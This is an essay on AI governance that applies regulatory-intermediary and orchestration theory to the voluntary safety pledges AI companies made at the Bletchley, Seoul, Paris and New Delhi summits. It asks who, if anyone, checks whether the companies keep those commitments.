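# Who stands between governments and AI companies? Regulatory-intermediary and orchestration theory applied to AI summit pledges

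## What AI companies have pledged at summits

An AI summit pledge is a voluntary commitment, not legally binding, that AI companies make and governments announce at an international AI summit. Summits have been held at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and a fifth is due in Geneva in 2027. The most detailed pledges were made in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish policies on severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to build or release a model.

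Political scientists have two theories of how a government or international body works through an intermediary to change firms' behaviour, the regulator–intermediary–target model and orchestration theory. It is hard to tell whether the summit pledges have such an intermediary, and the answer depends a good deal on what the companies signed.

### The White House and Bletchley

The practice began before the summits, in July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, to help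 users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to build systems that help with the world's large problems. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presents the Seoul pledges as building on these commitments and on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries had drawn up for AI developers.

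The UK hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's best-known product, the Bletchley Declaration, is an agreement among states. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 28 countries and the European Union as having joined it, including China and the United States. Companies took part on the second day, in a session on safety testing that the UK government recorded in a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). On the government side, the statement lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK. On the industry side, it lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, which had joined the declaration the day before,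 is not listed.

The companies agreed to fairly little there. They and the governments "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They accepted that developers have a responsibility to devise and run safety tests. Governments acknowledged their growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, before and after release, and said they planned to invest in the public capacity to do this. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing models, as its contribution.

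Some accounts make the agreement sound firmer than the chair's statement does. Singh and colleagues write that countries and companies agreed to state-led testing before deployment, and the UK government described the outcome at the time as a move away from leaving companies as the sole judges of safety. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers had yet to give the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Because the chair's statement sets no terms of access and no deadline for companies to hand anything over, it would be hard to show from the statement alone that any of the three had broken a promise.

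### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and on the first day they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

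Nine of the sixteen signatories have their headquarters in the United States, two in South Korea and two in the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral) and China (Zhipu) have one each. Location matters because several of the pledges refer to a company's "home government", which the signatories define as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. By this definition, the UK government, which convened the first summit, is not the home government of any signatory. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California.

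The central commitment made at Seoul is to publish a safety framework, a company's policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, before the summit in France. The conveners spread an existing practice to more firms. Several companies had begun to publish such policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation non-profit METR, and OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework. Seoul added a public promise to these firms' existing policies and gave the other firms a deadline for publishing their own. By December 2025, METR knew of twelve companies with published policies.

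The commitments fall under three outcomes. The wording below follows the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. Under Outcome 1, companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively (commitments I to V); under Outcome 2, they are accountable for developing and deploying their models safely (VI); and under Outcome 3, their approaches are appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

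| Commitment | What each company promises | Outside parties mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | To assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Independent evaluators, home governments and other bodies those governments consider suitable, whose results companies should consider "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risk becomes intolerable, to monitor how close a model is to them, and to explain the choice with examples | "Trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", who should give input |
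| III | To explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | None |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it | None |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this, and to contribute to best practice, standards and science | None |
| VI | To adhere to I–V, with internal accountability frameworks, assigned roles and enough resources | None |
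| VII | To be publicly transparent about I–VI, with two exceptions | The public; also trusted actors, including home governments or an "appointed body", "as appropriate" |
| VIII | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework | Governments, civil society, academics, the public |

Commitments I to IV form a procedure. A company decides in advance which risks it would consider intolerable, such as a model that could give an amateur serious help in building a biological weapon. It tests its models against that threshold and applies safeguards to keep them below it. If a model reaches the threshold anyway, the company follows the steps it wrote down beforehand and continues developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would fall below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the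 company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last clause drew most of the attention in 2024, and it is a strong commitment for a company to make. But the company sets the thresholds, runs the assessment and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the promise takes effect only if the company finds that its own model has failed. A company that sets high thresholds or interprets its results optimistically can avoid ever reaching that point. Publication is the main restraint. A footnote to the commitments adds that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, and a reader with both the framework and the test results could at least try.

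Two further provisions loosen the promise. Under the first, because the science is still developing, companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the change and the reasons for it. There is a sensible case for this, since methods for testing models quickly become outdated, and OpenAI's head of global affairs welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. Read literally, though, the provision applies to all eight commitments, so a company could weaken a threshold, publish its reasons and reasonably claim to have kept its word.

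The other concerns transparency. Companies may keep details from the public if releasing them would create more danger, or if it would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to what society would gain. The first exception is hard to dispute, since published details could help people defeat safeguards. The second requires weighing commercial interests against the benefit to society, which in practice the company does itself. Companies should still share any withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments.

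The commitment on thresholds also refers to home governments. A company's thresholds should align with the international agreements to which its home government is party, so the sixteen companies made slightly different commitments. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that ten countries and the European Union joined the leaders' declaration at the same summit. China and the United Arab Emirates did not join, though companies from both had signed the safety commitments.

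In addition to the numbered commitments, the companies affirmed a list of current best practices, from red-teaming to research on societal risks. The list follows the previous year's White House commitments almost item by item. The Seoul commitments added the frameworks, the thresholds and the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below those thresholds.

It is a little unclear whose rules these are. The UK government wrote that Britain and South Korea had "secured" the commitments from the companies. In the same press release, South Korea's minister, Lee Jong-ho, described them as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments. AGORA's archivists filed the document as a proposal from a private-sector company.

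Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the update, and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the American firms Nvidia and Magic AI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai. That made twenty signatories, eleven of them American and three Chinese.

### Paris and New Delhi

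The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to publish their safety frameworks by the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The summit's main document was a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, endorsed by 57 or 58 states (Singh and colleagues give both figures). The UK and the United States did not endorse it. British officials found the statement unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice-president said in his speech that the talk should turn to AI's opportunities and that European regulation could impede innovation. The UK, one of the two conveners that had obtained the companies' promise in Seoul, and the United States, home to most of those companies, were therefore at odds with the summit that served as the deadline.

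The public testing bodies changed focus at about the same time. Days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with national security as the first priority.

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. On 19 February its minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a new set of company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The seven international firms had also signed the Seoul pledges, which have no end date, so both sets now apply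 to them.

Companies made two commitments. The first is to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, so that policymakers have evidence on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. The second is to test how well AI systems work across languages and cultures, especially those that developers have neglected. The ministry expects organisations and governments to build datasets and benchmarks together for these tests, with "flexibility" over tools and methods, according to its text quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

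The New Delhi commitments are a different kind of promise from the Seoul ones. They contain no threshold and never require a company to hold a model back, and a company can keep them by publishing statistics and running more tests. They still have some bearing on safety, since evidence on jobs can reveal harm as well as benefit, and a model that misreads Tamil or Yoruba in a clinic is a safety problem of a sort. They are also more definite than the Seoul text about reporting. The Asia Group writes that companies should report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, where developers describe their own practices.

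Opinion at the summit was divided. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped for binding international agreements later (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates in the corridors had discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Singh and colleagues found that references to AI safety in the states' own texts also fell, from fifteen in the Bletchley Declaration to fourteen in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. Some ninety countries, including the UK and the United States, endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

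Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The organisers' two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The New Delhi signatories' findings on AI use are also due by the summit.

### A promise without a checker

The Seoul commitments are so far the only ones in the series under which a company might have to give something up, so it matters most who checks them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that they would ensure "transparency and accountability". Yet the outcome on accountability contains a single commitment, which commits a company only to reviewing its own governance, assigning its own staff and providing its own resources.

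Outsiders appear elsewhere in the text, but the wording is weaker. Companies "will" assess risks, set thresholds and be transparent to the public, but they only "should" consider outside evaluations, take input from trusted actors and share with them details withheld from the public, each time "as appropriate". In commitment VIII, signatories promise only to explain how outsiders help check whether a company follows its own framework, if they do, so a company could keep the commitment by saying that no outsiders are involved.

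The nearest thing to a checker in the Seoul text is the "appointed body" in commitment VII, which may receive information that a company keeps from the public. The signatories and conveners did not say which body this was, who would appoint it, or what it should do if it found that a company had fallen short. People close to the announcement seem to have had different candidates in mind, any of which might do the job. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Lee hoped that the companies would build cooperative networks with the AI safety institutes. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, looked forward to working with developers, governments and third-party evaluators to uphold high standards.

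## How the two theories explain governing through third parties

The Seoul text does not specify a checker, which could be the public, a state testing institute or a private evaluator. Whether any of these is an intermediary depends on the definition, and political scientists offer two. Under the regulator–intermediary–target (RIT) model, almost anyone who helps a rule change its target's behaviour qualifies. Orchestration theory is stricter because it requires the intermediary to be a third party that joins willingly and has the governor's support. The two theories overlap a good deal, partly because the lawyer Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal worked on both.

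### Rules without a world government

Abbott and Snidal started from the problem of regulating multinational business. A state normally regulates a firm by passing a binding law, inspecting the firm and punishing breaches. To do this across borders, states need a treaty or an international organisation. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) argues that neither had done so adequately. By one count it cites, production involved some 77,000 transnational firms with about 770,000 subsidiaries, plus millions of suppliers.

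NGOs and businesses began to fill the gap. NGOs campaigned for stricter rules on labour, human rights and the environment, often after scandals over sweatshops or disasters such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Businesses mostly fought binding rules, but more and more large firms accepted voluntary ones. Over about two decades, firms, NGOs and mixed groups set up a great many voluntary standards that apply directly to companies.

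Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *The Governance Triangle*, sort these schemes by who runs them. The triangle's three corners are states (including international organisations), firms, and NGOs (used loosely to include trade unions). The closer a scheme sits to a corner, the more that kind of actor dominates it. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *International regulation without international government*, divide the triangle into seven zones. One kind of actor dominates the schemes in each corner zone, two share control in each zone along the sides, and all three have a significant part in the middle zone.

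Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme for its own members, is in the firms' corner. The Forest Stewardship Council, in which companies and campaigners both help write the rules for certified timber, falls between firms and NGOs. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which covers what oil and mining companies pay to governments, is in the middle.

The triangle shows who takes part in a scheme, but a scheme can include all the relevant parties and still have nobody to inspect factories. So Abbott and Snidal also split regulation into five stages: agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. Few actors are good at all five. A chemical company knows its own plant better than a visiting inspector does, which helps with implementation, but it would be a poor choice as the only monitor of its own leaks. The Global Reporting Initiative had a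 gap in the later stages. In 2010, according to Abbott and Snidal, it largely confined itself to issuing standards for companies' sustainability reports and did not monitor, certify or enforce their use.

Their remedy was for states and international organisations to steer the private schemes, and they called the shortage of such steering an "orchestration deficit". Directive steering draws on public authority. For example, a government might reserve some benefit for firms that join a good scheme. Facilitative steering supports a scheme with money, advice or endorsement. They put more hope in facilitative steering because it requires less of governments, which had already failed to agree on much.

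### Orchestration: a willing third party

In those early papers, "orchestration" meant nearly any public steering of private rules. Abbott and Snidal later narrowed the term in work with Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines orchestration as a governor, the orchestrator, enlisting a willing intermediary to help reach a goal that the two share.

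An orchestrator cannot order anyone to help, so it first looks for what theorists call an "affine" intermediary, a third party that already has similar goals. It then offers material or ideational support. Material support, such as funding, lets the intermediary do more. Ideational support, which means guidance, formal approval or political endorsement, raises the intermediary's standing with the people it is trying to influence. Support also gives the orchestrator a little leverage, because the orchestrator can attach conditions and take the lead in defining the problem. But if the intermediary loses interest or pursues different goals, the orchestrator cannot force it to cooperate.

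Orchestration requires every part of this definition. A governor that can command its third party is delegating to it. If a governor deals directly with the target and cannot compel it, the theorists call this "collaboration". An NGO that takes up a cause without a governor enlisting or supporting it is not being orchestrated.

*Orchestration* (2015), the opening chapter of a book on international organisations, classifies governance by whether it is direct or goes through someone else, and by whether the governor's control is hard or soft. Real arrangements are often more mixed than the examples in the table.

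| | Direct: the governor deals with the target itself | Indirect: the governor works through a third party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hard: the governor can compel** | Hierarchy. A national agency sets binding emission limits for factories. | Delegation. A state hires a military contractor and can revoke the contractor's authority. |
| **Soft: the governor cannot compel** | Collaboration. The United Nations asks firms to follow the voluntary principles of its Global Compact. | Orchestration. The World Health Organization enlists independent networks that pass on news of outbreaks. |

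The Global Compact is a fair example of collaboration to the extent that the UN approaches firms directly. But Abbott and Snidal point out that many initiatives of this type also bring private actors into the regulatory process, and an initiative that used those actors to influence other firms would move towards orchestration.

In the right-hand column, "hard" and "soft" describe how much control the governor has over the third party, which can differ a lot from how much control the third party has over the target. For example, a certification body may work with a governor voluntarily and still be able to strip a firm of a valuable product label. A government can also tightly control an inspectorate that firms ignore.

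### How delegation and orchestration go wrong

Governors delegate and orchestrate for much the same reasons. They want something the third party has, such as expertise or access to the targets. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, depends on other agencies' local presence to manage climate adaptation in developing countries. Texas put webcams along the Mexican border and enlisted internet users to watch them for illegal activity. Sometimes governors use a third party because it is separate from them. States accept help more readily from the International Monetary Fund than from a former colonial power. An independent central bank makes a promise of low inflation easier to believe, and an outside court or panel can settle disputes about what a rule means.

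Abbott, Genschel and colleagues separate the two modes by the governor's control and the third party's motive. In delegation, a principal gives an agent conditional authority to do a task, pays for it, checks the work and can take the authority away. These controls let the principal choose the most capable agent without caring much about what the agent wants. But the agent may take the money and do less than it should, which theorists call agency slack. For example, from the 1980s many municipalities hired private companies to run their water supply under contracts that covered price, quality and maintenance. Many of these companies kept underinvesting in maintenance, and a number of towns took the service back in the 1990s and 2000s.

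Orchestration has the opposite weakness. The orchestrator cannot control its intermediary, so it must choose one that shares its goals and may have to settle for one that cannot achieve them. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted to reconcile the ethnic groups worked with local NGOs that wanted the same. These NGOs were multi-ethnic and multilingual, and were often run by women and young intellectuals. Because they refused to take sides, people on every side despised them, and they had little political effect. The donors could have made them more popular by encouraging them to pick a side, but that would have undermined the goal of reconciliation.

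A principal typically faces an agent that is capable but unwilling, whereas an orchestrator typically faces an intermediary that is willing but incapable. They therefore need different information. A principal has to find out what its agent is doing, but an orchestrator has to find out beforehand what a potential intermediary really wants, which is harder to observe and easier to fake.

Support can also make a third party less dependent on the government that provides it. After 1992, several European governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions that could resist foreign takeovers. As the banks expanded abroad, they depended less on their home markets. In the early 2010s, many of them lobbied for oversight at the European level and abandoned the governments that had helped them grow.

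Orchestration theorists acknowledge that, at its worst, orchestration becomes "whitewashing", in which a governor appears to act through partners who achieve nothing. They add that where delegation is impossible, the fair comparison is with no governance at all, and even a weak intermediary may be better than that. I would accept this with the qualification that a weak intermediary can also make people stop asking for a better one.

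The modes are hard to tell apart in practice. Governments hire weapons manufacturers under contracts that look like standard delegation, but they seldom cancel one because they fear that switching suppliers would lose money and embarrass them. Without a credible threat of cancellation, officials have to coax the manufacturer. The contract's terms are therefore a poor guide to how much control a governor has. A better guide is what the governor could credibly do if the other party stopped cooperating.

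### Six hypotheses about when orchestration occurs

The 2015 book, *International Organizations as Orchestrators*, edited by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, concentrates on organisations that have large ambitions and modest means. States charge them with everything from restraining violence to protecting biodiversity, and then give them narrow mandates and limited money. *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), the closing chapter, describes the puzzle as how such bodies can have an impact at all. The opening chapter had put forward six hypotheses about when they orchestrate, each with a short label. In paraphrase, an organisation is more likely to orchestrate under these conditions:

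1. **Capabilities:** it lacks some of what it would need to reach its goals in another way.
2. **Availability:** there are intermediaries with similar goals and the capabilities that it lacks.
3. **Focality:** others recognise it as the leading body in its field.
4. **Entrepreneurship:** its structure and culture encourage staff to try new policies.
5. **Goal divergence:** its member states disagree with one another or with the organisation.
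6. **Oversight:** its member states have only weak means of controlling it.

The first condition gives an organisation a motive to govern through third parties, and the second gives it the opportunity. Focality matters because a potential partner gains little from the endorsement of a body that has little influence. The last two conditions concern how far an organisation's staff can act before its members stop them. National governments differ here because they must deal with legislatures and courts, and can often use hard control if they want to.

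The book's case studies cover trade, finance, labour and the environment. The editors report that orchestration is pervasive and that the cases broadly confirm the hypotheses. The first claim needs some caution, because case studies are better at showing how orchestration works than how common it is. The editors also found, though they had not set out to test it, that states often welcome orchestration because it gives them some governance without requiring them to create a strong institution. This finding is more interesting, because it suggests that governments sometimes prefer the weak arrangements they complain about.

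### Regulator, intermediary and target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) loosens the conditions on the chain of orchestrator, intermediary and target. In this model, the regulator makes a rule, the target is the party whose behaviour the rule is meant to change, and the intermediary is any actor that works "directly or indirectly in conjunction with a regulator" to change it. The regulator can be a state, an international organisation or a private body, and its rule can be binding or voluntary. The Marine Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable fishing, is a regulator in this sense even though it can't make law.

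Under this definition, an intermediary need not be a volunteer or share the regulator's goals. It may be an accounting firm that cares only about its fee. The regulator may hire it, order it to act or never speak to it. The relationship can be very explicit, as when Fairtrade International contracts with a separate organisation, FLOCERT, to audit producers. It can also be tacit. A regulator that cannot inspect firms may require them to publish information because it expects activists to read it and put pressure on the firms. Those activists are intermediaries under this definition, but orchestration theory would count them only if the regulator had enlisted and supported them.

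This breadth makes RIT useful for comparing very different arrangements. But if a regulator only has to expect that somebody will watch, then nearly every published rule has an intermediary, and finding one is weak evidence that anyone is watching.

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal list four capacities that intermediaries need to be useful. Operational capacity is the ability to carry out work in the field, including getting access to the targets. Expertise covers both the rules and the business they address. Independence may be from the target, the regulator or both. Legitimacy depends on whether targets and other audiences accept the intermediary as the right body for the job. These capacities depend on the setting, so an auditor that is excellent in one industry may be useless in another.

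The article applies the five stages from Abbott and Snidal's earlier work to intermediaries, focusing mostly on the stages after a rule exists. The agenda-setting and negotiation stages recur when the regulator revises the rule.

| Stage | What an intermediary can do | What it needs most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Report where a rule is ambiguous, impractical or badly suited to local conditions | Experience of applying the rule |
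| Negotiation | Carry the targets' views to the regulator and mediate between them | Access to targets, and enough independence for the regulator to believe it |
| Implementation | Interpret the rule for a particular industry, write guides, train staff, compare the costs of different ways to comply | Expertise and operational capacity |
| Monitoring | Audit or inspect targets and certify those that comply | Expertise, access and independence from the target |
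| Enforcement | Publicise breaches, withdraw a certificate or label, settle disputes | Independence, and a sanction that the target minds |

One body can play several of these roles. FLOCERT audits and certifies producers, interprets Fairtrade's standards, settles disputes about labels and reports its experience back to Fairtrade. A voluntary standard can put real pressure on a producer when a certifier can withdraw a label that helps sell coffee. The theorists call this hardening soft regulation, and it is the main reason a rule without legal force can still matter.

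The RIT model adds the feedback in the first two rows to the older theories. The RIT paper argues that work on both delegation and orchestration gives too little attention to how intermediaries and targets influence the regulator. A regulator learns about its rule from them and then changes it. An independent intermediary can filter the targets' complaints, so that the regulator hears the reasonable ones without facing the targets' full pressure. The intermediary can also slip in its own requests.

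### Who chooses the intermediary

In *Enriching the RIT framework*, the conclusion to the same collection of studies, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) stress that it matters how an intermediary gets the role and who selects it. Often the regulator picks an existing organisation or, if none is suitable, creates one, as the European Union does when it forms a network of national regulators to help apply its rules. Sometimes intermediaries come forward on their own, and large inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas seek out this kind of work.

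In many schemes the target chooses its own auditor, because the rule only requires an audit from someone with the right accreditation. If the firm also pays the auditor, it can favour auditors who go easy on it, which is one route to capture. Accreditation and the auditor's reputation offer some protection. But accredited auditors certified a factory in Karachi shortly before a fire there in 2012, the case that did most to damage confidence in private auditing.

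The chain of three can also get longer. The US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors for all the country's imported food, so it enlists one set of intermediaries, independent bodies, to accredit another, the private auditors who check the food. The theorists note the risk of an infinite regress, since someone may then want to accredit the accreditors. Chains can form among targets as well. A retailer that signs up to a labour standard usually has to impose it on its suppliers, who may have to get certificates from their own auditors.

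Regulators, intermediaries and regulated firms can also form networks in which their roles overlap. A food producer may answer to several national regulators, an industry code and two or three private labels at once, each with its own inspectors, and the same inspection company may work for more than one of them. An industry association can be the intermediary for a rule that addresses its own members. Its interests may differ from theirs, since it acts for the industry and not for any one firm, but it still has close ties to them. An intermediary also becomes almost a second regulator if it interprets a vague rule for long enough.

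Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal concede in *Enriching the RIT framework* that their model is more complicated than the standard principal-agent account and still far simpler than reality. I think the model is most useful in practice as a set of questions: who made the rule, who has the job of checking compliance, who picked them, and what they could do about a breach. Orchestration theory better explains why a third party would agree to help.

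### Competence against control

The four orchestration theorists returned to delegation in a 2020 book, *The Governor's Dilemma*. A governor wants a competent intermediary. But as Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2020) summarises the problem, a more competent intermediary has more power over the governor, and tighter control would undermine its competence.

Central banks show why controlling an intermediary can do damage. A government sets up an independent bank so that people will believe its promise of low inflation. If ministers can overrule the bank whenever an election approaches, people stop believing the promise and the bank no longer serves its purpose. The European banks mentioned earlier show the risk of too little control, because they became very capable but their governments could no longer rely on them.

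The book distinguishes four ways to handle this, all of them indirect, so hierarchy and collaboration drop out. They differ in how the relationship begins and in how much control the governor keeps afterwards:

- In **delegation** the governor grants authority to an agent and keeps the power to rescind it, as with a military contractor.
- In **trusteeship** the governor grants authority and then leaves the intermediary substantial discretion over how to use it. Independent central banks and constitutional courts are the usual examples.
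- In **co-optation** the governor enlists someone who already has power of their own, and keeps strong control over how they use it. British rule in Sierra Leone began by winning over traditional local rulers and ended by suppressing those who would not go along.
- In **orchestration** the governor enlists a volunteer and has only soft influence over it from then on.

The 2015 article already described the central banks and Sierra Leone as mixtures of delegation and orchestration. Naming the mixtures is an improvement because it separates whether a governor created a body from how much control it has over that body. A governor may have little say over a body it created, while a body it had no part in creating may now depend on it completely.

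None of the four avoids the trade-off between expertise and control. A governor that cannot do the work itself either trusts someone who can or accepts worse work from someone it can control. The trade-off is sharpest when few organisations have the expertise, because the governor cannot threaten to hire another.

### Outbreak networks and investors

News of an epidemic can reduce a country's trade and deter visitors, so its government may prefer not to report it. Some member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, wanted to remain the only source of reports on outbreaks within their borders, and the WHO depended on what they chose to report. When the internet made it possible to collect and spread such news without a health ministry's help, the WHO enlisted new networks that did so.

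In orchestration theory's terms, the World Health Organization (WHO) was the orchestrator, the networks were the intermediaries and the member states were the targets. The networks were affine because they too wanted news of disease to get out quickly. Unlike the WHO, they had a source of information that did not run through governments. The WHO gave them ideational support, because its attention lent their reports more weight than an unofficial message would have had. In the five-stage scheme, the networks' main task was monitoring.

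Formal delegation would have been difficult, because member states might have blocked a proposal to give outsiders authority to report on them. Orchestration attracted less notice. By the time states noticed, the networks had proved useful against SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003, and the states ratified the arrangement. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues treat the case as an example of using orchestration to get around governments that could have vetoed a more formal arrangement. It also fits the hypotheses on capabilities, availability and goal divergence well. I would be a little careful about generalising from it, though, because the networks were helped by the timing of the epidemic.

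RIT also shows that the regulator and its target overlapped in this case. The states targeted by the reporting effort were also the members who govern the World Health Organization. They could have shut the networks out but chose not to.

In the second case, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) enlisted large investors for the Principles for Responsible Investment, which the UN launched in 2006. UNEP has long worked with private bodies and also helped to create the Global Reporting Initiative. Investors who sign the Principles, including pension funds and asset managers, promise to consider environmental and social issues when they invest and to raise these issues with the companies they own. UNEP has no authority over an oil company's emissions, but a pension fund with a large holding in that company has a vote and can ask for a meeting with the board.

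Here firms are the intermediaries, and the companies they invest in are the targets. The book's chapter on the case is titled "Governing where focality is low". The case is an awkward fit for the third hypothesis because UNEP orchestrated without being the recognised leader in finance. It could offer the UN's name and an argument that environmental risks are also financial risks.

The investors' motives were more mixed than those of the outbreak networks, which exist to spread news of epidemics. Investors aim to earn a return, so their goals match UNEP's only as long as responsible investment does not cost too much. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues warn that orchestration tends to fail when a task would expose the intermediary to serious losses, because volunteers have little reason to accept them.

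The investors were also both targets and intermediaries. UNEP first had to get them to change their own habits, and they became intermediaries only when they asked the companies they owned to change too. If a signatory revises its own policies but never raises the subject with a company, UNEP is simply collaborating with a financial firm.

Firms that act as intermediaries are also badly placed to apply the rules to themselves. The theorists give the example of early modern states, which relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes. The notables did not reliably tax themselves. The treasury lost that money, and it lost more when other taxpayers noticed and began to resist. States eventually gave the job to paid officials under strict control.

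## Why governments asked for pledges instead of making rules

In the RIT model, the regulator is whoever makes the rule, even a voluntary one. The UK and South Korea are the obvious candidates at Seoul because they convened the summit, but neither had much legal power over the firms that signed. No published study appears to apply RIT or orchestration theory to the summit pledges, so the interpretation below is based on the theorists' definitions, the wording of the pledges and what ministers said about them.

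### Two conveners and six home governments

In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, the UK and South Korea are named only at the start, as the governments announcing that the companies had agreed. The companies have no specific obligations to either of them. The provisions on outside advice and confidential details refer instead to the companies' home governments. For Samsung and Naver, that was South Korea, one of the conveners. The other fourteen companies answered, if to any government, to those of the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, Canada or France. The UK had therefore helped to obtain promises under which companies would share confidential details with other governments, and with the UK only if they chose to count it among their "trusted actors".

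Ministers sometimes got this wrong. In the House of Commons debate on the Seoul summit, two days after the announcement, the junior technology minister Saqib Bhatti said that companies from the US, the United Arab Emirates, China "and, of course, the UK" had signed, although none of them was British by the signatories' own definition.

The signatories also left open what information a home government should receive. Belfield (2025) was still working on that question eight months after Seoul, in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*. In a parallel effort, 27 nations had agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological and chemical weapons (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 2024). Chris Bryant, who spoke for the Labour opposition in the Commons, asked what legal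 force these thresholds would have in Britain, but Bhatti's reply did not address this.

Several parties shared the regulator's job. The conveners set the agenda and brokered the wording, the companies write the thresholds that give the rule its content, and the home governments may advise. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states keep the decisive voice in AI diplomacy from agenda-setting through to implementation. He notes that the British, Korean and French governments led the preparation of their summits, while companies and civil society took part by invitation, in ad hoc roles. His argument is convincing for agenda-setting, but he is mainly concerned with agreements among states, and carrying out the Seoul pledges was largely up to the companies.

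### What each government could compel in 2024

The United States mattered most because nine of the sixteen signatories were based there. In October 2023 President Biden had issued Executive Order 14110 on advanced AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists four kinds of requirement then emerging for developers: notifying the government before a very large training run, describing their security, reporting large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. The usual threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which by his account was more than anyone had yet used to train a model, so the duties were aimed at the next generation of models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies,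 and that robust regulation would need an act of Congress. The federal government could ask for information, but it had no general licensing power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

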